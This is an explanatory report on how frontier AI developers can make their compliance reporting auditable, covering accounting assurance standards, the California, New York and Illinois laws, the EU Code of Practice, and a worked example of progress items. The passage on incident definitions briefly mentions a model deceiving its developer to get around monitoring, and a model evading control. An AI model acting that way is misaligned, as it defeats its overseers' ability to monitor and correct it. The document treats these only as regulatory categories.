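# Auditable reporting of compliance progress by AI companies

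## What makes a compliance report auditable

A compliance report is a company's account of how far it has met the requirements of a law, a code, a standard or its own public pledge. The report is auditable if an independent outsider can check it against evidence and could find it wrong. In AI, these companies are mainly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose models. US state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute. Depending on their size and where they operate, frontier developers must now assess the risks of their models, report serious incidents and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Each such requirement is called a duty.

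Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer meets its duties. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write that the people who put a framework into practice are better informed about it than almost everyone else, including the company's own board and much of its staff. Publishing more would only partly close this gap in information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret, so readers need someone who can examine private records on their behalf.

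The duties are recent. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Homewood and colleagues count 12 companies that had published a safety framework by May 2025. Binding duties arrived in 2025, when the European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply and California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53. In *Trust but Verify*, a report by a team that Scott Singer led at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) explains that under California's approach companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The law firm DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), identifies the Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, as the first state law to require third-party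 audits of AI models, though the audit duty starts in 2028 at the earliest.

### A claim that can turn out false

A developer might publish the sentence "we take safety testing seriously" or the sentence "57 of 60 releases had a signed risk review before launch" (both are invented examples).

An auditor can check the count. She asks for a list of releases from the deployment system rather than from the safety team, because a team that forgot a review may also have forgotten the release. This tests completeness, which means that a list leaves out nothing that belongs in it. She then opens the 57 reviews, checks that each signatory had the authority to sign, and compares the date of each signature with the launch date. If she finds 63 releases, or four signatures dated two days after launch, the claim is false, and a second auditor with the same records would find the same thing. Nothing in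 the company's files could show that the sentence about taking testing seriously is false, because a developer that skipped every test could write it, as could one with a large safety budget.

The count of 57 out of 60 also shows that three launches went ahead without a review. Each is a deviation, a case in which the developer did not follow a duty or one of its own procedures. Whether these deviations matter depends on materiality, the size or seriousness at which a deviation would change a reader's judgement. The developer has a compliance problem, but its report is accurate. The report would be false if the developer had reported 60 out of 60.

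The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a draft from May of that year, included a ban on materially false or misleading statements by large developers about their compliance with their own frameworks. A ban like this gives companies a reason to make vague claims, which carry much less legal risk than specific ones, since nobody can prove that a company did not take testing "seriously". Requiring companies to be truthful therefore does little unless they must also be specific.

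### The five requirements

A report is auditable if it states its criteria, makes a specific claim, provides evidence from the time of the event, names a responsible party, and allows an independent person to reach the same conclusion from that evidence. Accountants have worked with similar conditions for years. Their main rulebook for checking sustainability reports, statements of legal compliance, and anything else other than historical financial accounts is the international standard ISAE 3000. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISAE (UK) 3000* (2020) is the British edition.

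Criteria are the stated requirements against which an auditor judges a report. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations do not qualify. The standard gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases, with different results for the same customers. The word "release" is also ambiguous. If an updated version of an existing model counts as a release, 57 of 60 might become 57 of 140. The number is therefore auditable only with its definitions printed next to it.

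Evidence has to date from the time of the events it documents, because a review that staff write in March for a January launch mostly shows what they remember or wish they had done. Auditors working under the Financial Reporting Council's text have to deal with evidence that should exist but does not, whether because the company's retention policy removed it, its information systems were inadequate, the company restricted access, or the auditor was appointed too late. A developer controls most of these causes.

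The responsible party is whoever is accountable for the matter under audit, and it should preferably acknowledge that responsibility in writing. A developer that hires an auditor remains responsible and still needs its own reasonable basis for what it reports.

ISAE 3000 offers a useful test for the last requirement, although the standard applies it to the auditor's own working papers. An experienced practitioner with no previous connection to the job must be able to understand from those papers what the auditor did, what the evidence was, and how the auditor reached the main judgements. The same test, applied to the developer's records, describes an audit trail fairly well, since an audit trail is a set of records that lets an outsider reconstruct who did what, when, and on what evidence.

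Assurance is the confidence that an independent auditor's conclusion gives. An auditor must not accept work as an assurance engagement if suitable criteria are missing or she does not expect to get the evidence she needs, unless a law obliges her to. She may still be able to audit the parts of the subject that have suitable criteria, but may then have to make clear that her conclusion covers only those parts. A developer that writes vaguely can therefore end up with an audit of only the few things it stated precisely. Even a good audit leaves some doubt, because auditors test selectively and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

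### The developer, the auditor and the readers

An audit of this kind involves three parties. The developer is responsible for the subject matter and usually writes the report. The auditor tests the report. The readers, who may be regulators, customers, investors, insurers or the general public, rely on the result. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, says that either the developer or the readers may hire the auditor, who must demonstrate independence in both cases. Under the Illinois law, the developer hires the auditor.

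The choice of criteria depends on who will read the report. Under ICAEW's guidance, an auditor who cannot know this in advance should accept the work only if they can identify a typical reader, since otherwise there may be no way to judge whether the criteria are suitable. A hospital that buys access to a model wants to know whether that version went through a risk review. A state official may care more about a model that the developer uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues stress that such models can also cause harm. A count of 60 public releases helps the hospital but not the official, because it leaves out internal models.

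### What an audit is not

People in AI policy use "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" loosely. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen (2025) warns that the terms risk losing their meaning and that the confusion leads people to expect different things from the same exercise. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are met (reproduced on the European Union Agency for Railways' page *Audit*). This definition includes internal audits by the organisation itself, so the word alone does not imply an outside auditor, though the Illinois law specifies an independent third party.

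Suppose a developer launches a model and says it reviewed the risks beforehand. That statement is a self-report. It may well be true, and it draws on better access than most outsiders will ever have, but the company is assessing its own work. An audit starts from the self-report, so the two complement each other.

In a model evaluation, testers examine the June model itself, for instance by checking whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have run such tests before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety issues the tests uncovered. But a test score doesn't show whether the company held the launch until someone had signed the review. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations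 that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Certification is closer to an audit and is usually based on one. A certification body checks a company against a published standard and issues a certificate, which is all most readers see. Anthropic, for example, holds a certificate for ISO 27001, an information security standard. Such a certificate is informative about how a company manages information security, but a developer could hold one and still have launched the June model without the biological-risk review its own framework promised.

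A government inspection differs from a private audit mainly in the inspectors' power. Inspectors choose their own questions, can often compel answers, and work for an authority that may impose penalties. A private auditor has whatever access the contract or the law provides, and exerts influence mainly through the conclusion she signs.

### Following procedures and being safe

Homewood and colleagues distinguish checking whether a company follows its safety framework (a compliance review) from checking whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, are enough to contain the risk (an adequacy review). A good compliance result therefore does not show that a company's models are safe, although readers often take it that way.

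A company can have a better compliance record than another and still be less safe. One developer might sign all 60 of its reviews on a template that omits the most dangerous thing its model can do, while another might miss three reviews, all for small updates to a model that could hurt nobody. The gap between compliance and safety can be wide in frontier AI because developers largely write the frameworks that auditors hold them to, so a company can improve its record by weakening its own requirements. The accountants' standard partly guards against this. Under it, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if the result would mislead its readers, and an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if those readers helped choose the criteria.

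Brundage and colleagues want auditors to go beyond compliance by judging a company's practices against industry best practice as well as its own policies, and by defining metrics themselves where the company's preselected ones fall short. Such an audit would tell readers more, but it would depend on evaluations that nobody can yet build reliably. Compliance is a narrower question that is easier to answer for now, because an auditor can use ordinary methods to establish, for example, whether a signature came before a launch. It still matters, since a strong framework protects no one if staff ignore it, and Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. Homewood and colleagues also list a false sense of security among the risks of these reviews, which could happen if readers take "complied" to mean "safe".

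### What progress adds

Compliance means that a company did what it had to on a given date or over a given period. Progress is a change over time, so a report of it also needs a starting point, a target and a date. For example, a developer that reviewed 57 of 60 releases in a half-year can report progress by adding that it reviewed 41 of 58 in the previous half-year and aims to review every release from July 2027 onwards.

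Climate reporting already has rules for much of this. IFRS S2, the IFRS Foundation's standard for climate disclosures, requires a company with a climate target to disclose the period the target covers, the base period from which it measures progress, and any milestones. The company must also disclose whether a numerical target is absolute or relative to some measure of activity. This distinction matters for AI too. Suppose a developer doubles its releases from 60 to 120, and the number released without a review rises from three to five. The share released without a review still falls, from 5 per cent to about 4.2 per cent. A developer that can choose its measure afterwards can report whichever one improved.

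Of the things that make a report auditable, comparability between periods is the easiest to lose. If a developer decides this year that minor updates are no longer "releases", its record may improve without any change in conduct. The developer should explain the change and recalculate earlier figures using the new definition. Under IFRS S1, the general companion standard, companies disclose revisions to their targets and explain the reasons, according to CGMA's *What are the general requirements for disclosure of sustainability-related financial information?* In a Financial Reporting Council paper on adopting these standards in Britain, some members of the technical committee complain that, in practice, companies are inconsistent about the base year, period and scope of their targets.

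A commitment is easier for outsiders to check when it has a date. In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord promising "robust internal controls" and an external auditor, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. In December they agreed to hire the auditor by the 31st, so outsiders can now tell whether a company is late. But nothing sets a date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, so a company could meet the deadline without ever seeing a result. For any target, an auditor can confirm that the company set it and test the results so far, but evidence that the company will meet it is always weaker than evidence about past results.

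### From duty to consequence

Auditable reporting is a chain of steps that leads from a duty to a consequence. For example, a developer may promise to review catastrophic risks before each release. The developer turns this promise into a progress item, which states one duty in measurable form, with an owner, a baseline, a target, a date and named evidence. Staff record each review they carry out, with a signature and the time, and an auditor tests the reported count against those records. The finding then has a consequence, such as a corrected report, a delayed launch, a penalty, or a customer who buys elsewhere. Each step depends on the one before it, because staff need a measurable item to know what to record, and the auditor needs records to test the count. The consequence also affects the earlier steps, because a developer that loses nothing from a bad finding has little reason to keep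 accurate records.

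## The laws and standards a developer can be measured against

An auditor can test a company against a duty only if the duty is written in terms she can apply. Three US state laws and an EU code now contain most of the duties specific to frontier developers. Developers can also follow voluntary standards from ISO and NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. Auditors can draw criteria from all of these, but some parts make much better criteria than others.

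### What makes criteria suitable

ISAE 3000, the accountants' standard, asks for five qualities:

- Relevant criteria lead to a report that helps its readers make decisions.
- Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change those decisions.
- Reliable criteria lead different auditors to much the same result.
- Neutral criteria are free from bias, such as a tilt towards results that flatter the company.
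- Understandable criteria are clear to the people who will read the report.

Readers must also be able to see the criteria, since "complied" means little unless they know what the company complied with. If a law sets the criteria, or a recognised expert body issued them after a transparent process, an auditor may presume they are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. That presumption is of limited help here because the state legislatures left developers to write much of the content.

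### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the New York and Illinois laws use the same core template, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53, as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

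Most of the duties fall on large developers. A start-up with revenues of $200 million that trains such a model must publish the model's release date and intended uses and report serious incidents, but it does not need a framework or have to disclose its risk assessments.

Revenue is easy to check because accountants already audit it, but outsiders without the developer's records can only estimate training compute. California's legislature seems to have recognized this problem. By January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, and must consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify who is covered.

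A large developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework on ten topics. The topics include the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that then apply, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using models inside the company. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

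The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

An auditor can easily confirm that a framework exists, that it mentions all ten topics and that an update appeared on time. Judging whether the developer has written enough about each topic is harder, because SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" the same ten. That wording probably helps, but two auditors could still disagree about how much detail is enough.

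Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when or before it launches a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the report. Illinois calls for the summaries to be in a machine-readable format, which would let outsiders compare launches using software.

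The contents of this report are easier to audit than the event that triggers it, because none of the three laws defines "substantially modified". Each large developer describes in its framework how it decides which updates are substantial. A developer that counts few updates as substantial will have to produce few reports, and an auditor who accepts its definition will find none missing.

The transparency report covers only models that a developer makes available to others, so the states impose a separate duty for internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send state officials a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models they use themselves. California lets the developer choose the other schedule, while New York has to agree to it, and the wording in Illinois suggests that the state must agree there too. A developer that did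 no assessment in a quarter may have nothing to send, so an auditor who finds no summary has to check the framework to see whether an assessment was due.

### Incident deadlines

California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give it 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

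The states also count their reporting deadlines from different moments. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident, and Illinois from when the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York uses the Illinois test alongside the developer's own determination. The Illinois test is easier to audit because an auditor can reconstruct from messages and incident tickets what staff knew on a given day. Under California's test, a company might argue that it only "discovered" an incident once its lawyers had finished their review.

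All three laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of model weights falls under the clause on unauthorised access only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased. An auditor can check in an afternoon whether the developer filed its reports on time, but to find reports it should have filed, she would have to read through the events it decided were not incidents.

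Each state can also accept a federal rule on incident reporting in place of its own. A developer that wants to use the federal rule must declare this to the state, so an auditor must find out which criteria apply before testing anything.

### When the duties begin

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Published summaries give different start dates for the Illinois law. The law firm Cooley gives a single date, 1 January 2028, while the law firm Wilson Sonsini says the law takes effect in two stages, with most provisions starting a year earlier.

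The statute supports the second reading. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 2028 date applies to the duty to have a framework and to the yearly independent audit. The clauses on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incidents set no later date, so they take effect with the Act on 1 January 2027.

In 2027, Illinois will require large developers to summarise the assessments they made under their frameworks, though it will not yet require them to have a framework. This should matter little in practice, since California already requires one.

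New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement. New York's statement lists the company's main owners and contacts. The state had opened registration by November 2026, ahead of a 1 January deadline, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Filing is among the easiest duties in these laws to check, but the form contains almost no information about risk.

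### How the state laws score

The state laws provide reliable criteria where they specify a document, its contents or a deadline. How relevant those criteria are depends on the reader. An emergency official presumably cares about incidents that could kill more than 50 people, while a hospital that buys access to a model may care more about wrong dosages. The laws don't cover wrong dosages, so for the hospital the criteria are also incomplete.

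New York's experience shows how hard it is to make such a law clear. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature responded by aligning the act with California's law, which leaves most of the specifics to the developers. But the amended act also gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which it could perhaps use to settle how much detail a framework needs.

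### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act reaches more developers than the state laws because its compute threshold, 10^25 operations, is a tenth of theirs. The EU's AI Office can also exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. The Act states its duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice explains how a developer can meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, so it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, a year before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the chapter with the three state laws in a note it updated in July 2026.

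Each signatory writes a safety and security framework and shares it with the AI Office. The framework explains how the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and who inside the company is responsible. The Code covers largely the same risks as the state laws but adds harmful manipulation.

The signatory also submits a model report before it places a covered model on the EU market. The report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, explains why the signatory considers its risks acceptable, and sets out the safeguards and the involvement of any independent evaluators. The signatory publishes summaries of the framework and the model report only if, and to the extent that, this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Customers may therefore have almost none of the information they need to judge a company's compliance, even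 when the AI Office has all of it.

The Code specifies more of what the work must include than the state laws do. A state law makes a large developer disclose how much it used outside evaluators, but a developer that used none could say so and still comply. Under the Code, signatories should bring in independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, and again at least every six months for their most capable models. The Code also recommends that evaluation teams get at least 20 business days with a model before release. An auditor can check whether a developer followed these provisions by counting the days and reading its contracts with evaluators.

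The exceptions and adjectives are harder for a non-expert to check. A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if its new model is "similarly safe or safer", which only an expert could confirm. Evaluators should have "adequate" access, information and computing power. Under the security rules, signatories must state which attackers they intend to keep away from their models, and the list must include at least insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. Anyone can check that the list exists, but only security specialists can say whether the defences would hold.

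The Code's incident deadlines depend on the harm:

- 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

While an incident remains unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of the resolution. If someone stole a developer's model weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would have to tell the AI Office within five days but might not have to report the theft to the three states.

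The Code is more neutral than a company's own framework because independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, though developers and many others commented on the drafts. Developers still write the frameworks it calls for, but the Code sets minimum requirements for what they must promise.

### Duties in other countries

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to have a system for handling safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry. Vietnam's law instead attaches duties to the risk class of each AI system. High-risk systems must undergo conformity assessments, audits and independent testing before deployment and again after significant changes, according to Cooley.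 Medium- and low-risk systems carry lighter duties such as transparency and incident reporting. A developer that reports model by model for California would therefore need a separate list of systems for Vietnam, because one model may be used in dozens of systems with different risks.

### The NIST and ISO standards

The state laws require each framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. The obvious candidates are the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

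NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024. A year later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on NIST to revise the framework. Version 1.0 divides risk management into four functions. An organisation governs its AI work through policies and clear responsibilities, maps the setting in which a system will operate and the harms it could cause, measures those risks, and manages them in order of priority. NIST lists outcomes for the organisation to reach under each function.

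The framework is voluntary, and NIST did not write it as a checklist, so auditors will have trouble using it as one. For example, one outcome is that the organisation has mechanisms to inventory its AI systems, with resources that match its risk priorities. An auditor can ask to see the inventory, but the organisation sets the priorities, and two auditors might well disagree about whether the resources match them. The NIST outcomes are relevant criteria and cover a great deal, but they are not reliable until the developer makes them more exact.

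ISO/IEC 42001, first published in December 2023, suits an audit better because it sets out requirements. It describes a management system for AI, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to direct its work. A company that follows it needs an AI policy, a repeatable way of assessing risk, assessments of how its systems affect people and society, internal audits, and regular reviews by senior management. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must explain which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. An outside body can certify the company's management system.

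A company that meets every requirement of ISO/IEC 42001 may still have a dangerous model. The standard contains no capability threshold and no test that a model has to pass, and the company decides which parts of its business the management system covers and how much risk to accept. A developer could find that a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon, have the right manager accept the risk in writing, and launch the model while following its management system perfectly. An auditor who samples the company's assessments might also never see the one for that model. Compliance with the standard is evidence that a company has orderly habits, but assessing a particular model requires other criteria.

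### Criteria that developers write themselves

The most important criteria in the state laws are the ones developers write themselves. A large developer must follow its own framework, and a breach can cost it up to $1 million in California. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation, but $3 million for each later one.

Suppose one developer promises to "evaluate biological risks as appropriate before major releases". Another promises to run a named set of tests for the same risks before every release, give outside experts 15 working days with the model, and hold the launch if the model scores above a stated level. If the second developer gives its experts only 12 days, it has broken its framework. The first could give outsiders no access at all and still claim to comply. An auditor would therefore report a deviation at the second developer, even though it had probably done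 more than the first.

The good-faith defence in these laws makes this worse. It protects a developer whose false statement was honest and reasonable in the circumstances, but not one that fails to follow its framework. In New York the penalty depends on the violation's severity, so three missing days would presumably cost little, but a company lawyer who reads both promises will still prefer the vague one.

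A developer can also weaken its framework later. It has to publish any material change with a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. It may also redact parts of the published framework to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. Readers of the public version could learn that a developer met a requirement without seeing what the requirement was.

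In SB 53, California's legislature found that developers' voluntary reports were not consistent enough and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law has made reporting mandatory, but the reports are only partly standardised because each company writes its own framework, and two developers with perfect compliance records may have promised very different things.

Defenders of this approach reply that a fast-changing field needs flexible rules. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad policies if they act too early and may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by first letting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, choose their own practices. Later rules can then be based on the evidence the companies disclose. This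 argument has considerable merit. If legislators had required a particular biology test in 2025, developers might now be spending time on a test that is no longer very informative.

But the reply only supports letting developers choose and change their safeguards, not letting them describe those safeguards vaguely. A developer could rewrite its framework every month and still state in each version who must do what, before which event, and what record they must keep. A state could require these details while leaving the choice of safeguards to the developer. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

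Requiring developers to be precise would not solve everything, since a developer might promise only one easy test. An auditor could check that promise with complete confidence, but readers would learn very little about safety. States would probably also have to set some minimum content, as the EU Code does.

### Which duties an auditor can check yes or no

Most of the common duties have one part that an auditor can check against a document or a date and another that requires expert judgement. In the table, "states" means California, New York and Illinois.

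| Duty | Where it applies | Can be checked yes or no | Needs expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a framework | States, EU Code | Does it exist, and does it cover every required topic? | Does it say enough about each topic, and are the risk thresholds sensible? |
| Follow the framework | States, EU Code | Did each step with a date or a number happen? | Did the developer do what was "appropriate" or "adequate"? |
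| Keep the framework up to date | States, EU Code | In the states, did a yearly review take place, and did the developer publish and justify material changes within 30 days? | Was a change material, and did new risks call for one? |
| Report on each new model | States, EU Code | Did the report appear by launch with every required item? | Was an updated model different enough to need a report, and is the account of its risks fair? |
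| Involve outside evaluators | EU Code; states require disclosure only | Did they have a contract, and how many days of access did they get? | Were they competent, and did they have enough access to find problems? |
| Summarise risks from internal use | States | Did the summary arrive on schedule? | Did the assessment look for the right dangers? |
| Report serious incidents | States, EU Code | Did the report arrive within the deadline? | Did an event qualify, and when did staff know enough to report it? |
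| Protect model weights | States, EU Code | Has the developer described its security measures, and are they in place? | Would they stop a capable attacker? |
| Make someone responsible for risk | States, EU Code, NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 | Does a named person hold each role? | Do these people have the authority and resources to do the job? |
| Avoid misleading statements | States | Do the stated counts and dates match the records? | Would a statement mislead a reader about something that matters? |

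## Turning a legal duty into progress that can be measured

Most duties that an auditor can check with a yes-or-no answer concern a single event, such as publishing a report by launch. To show progress, a developer needs something it can count the same way every year. A progress item provides this by stating one duty in measurable form.

Larkfield, a fictional developer, promises in its framework to review its risk assessment before each release, and California requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. In 2025 Larkfield made 50 releases, and 30 of them (60 per cent) had a signed review before launch. Its target for 2026 was 100 per cent. At the end of 2026 it reported that 57 of 60 releases (95 per cent) had a signed review before launch.

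### From a duty to a progress item

Larkfield's promise requires three actions: someone compares the risk assessment with the version about to launch, a manager with authority accepts or rejects the result, and the launch waits for that decision. Larkfield could do the first two every time and still break its promise by launching on Monday and signing the decision on Wednesday. It should therefore split the duty so that each action can pass or fail separately. The progress item below covers the last action, because if a launch waited for a signature, someone must have signed.

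Each action then needs a control, which is the procedure that makes it happen. Larkfield's deployment system blocks the launch of any version that lacks a review number. A memo telling engineers to wait would also be a control, but a weaker one, because they might forget it.

The owner should be one person with the power to stop a launch. If Larkfield gave the item to a committee, nobody in particular would have to explain the failures. Many other people will have a part in the work, and *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a matrix for recording who has what kind of responsibility at each stage of a system's life.

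Larkfield also has to decide in advance which records count as evidence, since staff who decide later will tend to pick whatever they can find. It should use the same kinds of records for the baseline. If Larkfield accepted only complete signatures in 2025 but accepted an approving email in 2026, some of its improvement would come from the looser rule. A company without usable records for the earlier year should report its baseline as unknown and start from the first year it measured properly.

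Targets are easy to word badly. "100 per cent by the end of 2026" could mean every release during 2026 or only those after it. Larkfield means every release during the year, so it missed its target despite improving by 35 percentage points, and should report both facts. Some targets have a date but no measure. When Anthropic postponed a model by six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a further delay was possible "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Outsiders can't use that statement to judge in January whether the progress was sufficient.

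The last choice is a scale for grading the control. A simple one has three grades: planned, in place, and shown to work throughout a period (operating effectiveness). Larkfield decides beforehand that the top grade requires six months in which no launch bypasses the check. Kim and colleagues use a more detailed rubric that compares each stage of a system's development with best practice. They tried their framework on two AI systems and interviewed six experts about it, so the evidence for it is still preliminary. A detailed rubric can show smaller improvements, but it also gives assessors more to disagree about.

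| Part | Larkfield's entry |
|---|---|
| Duty | Hold each release until a manager has signed a review of the risk assessment |
| Control | The deployment system blocks any version without a review number |
| Owner | Head of model risk |
| Evidence | Signed review with version number and time; launch time from the deployment system |
| Baseline | 30 of 50 releases in 2025 (60 per cent) |
| Target and date | Every release from 1 January to 31 December 2026 |
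| Result | 57 of 60 releases (95 per cent); target missed |
| State of the control | In place, but not yet shown to work over six months |

### What readers need besides the percentage

Larkfield's definition of a release, printed beside its figure, covers new model weights, and new tools that let a model act, whenever they are offered to anyone outside the company. It excludes models that only staff use and changes to safety filters.

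It also explains where the 60 came from. Staff exported a list from the deployment system on 5 January 2027 and compared it with customer invoices, in case a team had supplied a model by another route. An auditor can later repeat the count from her own sources.

Then come the failures. In 2024, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that developers should tell governments and independent experts about cases in which their risk procedures did not work or staff did not adopt them. Larkfield publishes an account of all three:

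- On 14 March, engineers launched an urgent fix through an emergency route that skipped the check. A manager signed the review two days later, and Larkfield added the check to the emergency route on 30 April.
- On 9 July, a team supplied a customised model to one business without realising that this was a release. A review on 20 August found no new risk. The deployment system has covered customised models since 30 September.
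- On 2 November, a senior manager overrode the check while the only authorised reviewer was on leave, and launched a version that could run code on customers' computers. The review was still unfinished at the end of the year. Larkfield promises to appoint deputy reviewers by 15 January 2027 and finish the review by 31 January.

A review done after launch can still find a danger, but it can't raise the count of on-time reviews from 57 to 58. Larkfield leaves that count unchanged and tracks repairs separately. For each failure, it gives one date for completing the missing review and another for removing the cause, since a company that catches up on reviews without fixing the cause will probably miss more of them.

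The November failure is the most serious because it involved a major release. Larkfield classes eight of its 60 releases as major, and only seven of those (87.5 per cent) had a review in time. The failure also prevents the control from reaching the top grade before May 2027.

### Keeping the figures comparable

Suppose version 3 of Larkfield's framework, which takes effect in January 2027, counts changes to safety filters as releases. The company made 40 such changes in 2026 and reviewed 22 of them in time. Under the new definition, its 2026 result falls from 57 of 60 (95 per cent) to 79 of 100 (79 per cent). If in 2027 it reviews 90 of 100 releases in time, a reader who compares this with the original 95 per cent will think the company got worse, although under the new definition it improved by 11 percentage points.

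Larkfield should publish both 2026 figures, each with the version of the framework it is based on. If it has no records of filter changes in 2025, it should leave the restated figure for that year blank rather than guess. It can also report the old measure for one more year, so readers have two years of overlap.

The report should label corrections of mistakes differently from changes of definition, because a correction, unlike a change of definition, is evidence about the quality of Larkfield's records. For example, if staff discover in March that they left out an unreviewed release, the 2026 figure becomes 57 of 61, and the report should label that change as a correction.

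The underlying numbers matter because a company can change the standard it is measured against. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several cases in which it had not fully followed its own safety policy, including a round of evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval ended. Anthropic said the extra time had produced better evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but the same delay would now count as on time, so "no late evaluations" under the new policy would not show that Anthropic had become more punctual. The number of days between evaluations could still be compared across the two policies.

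A clarification can also change a definition. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress, and in April 2026 the company specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. Someone who had thought it meant productivity might have expected the company to cross the threshold at a quite different time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists policy changes since the previous report, including two revised thresholds, in a section near the start, which is a good place for them.

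Version numbers help little if readers can't find what changed. In 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on a change to an early promise about ASL-4, a planned higher tier of safeguards. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight the change, though it linked to a marked-up PDF that discussed it. A public list of changed and dropped targets would have made the change easier to find. Each entry should give the old and new wording, the date, the reason, and how far the company had got toward the old target. If the deadline has already passed, the company should grade the old target before replacing it, so that it can't relabel a failure as a revision.

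### Measures that mislead

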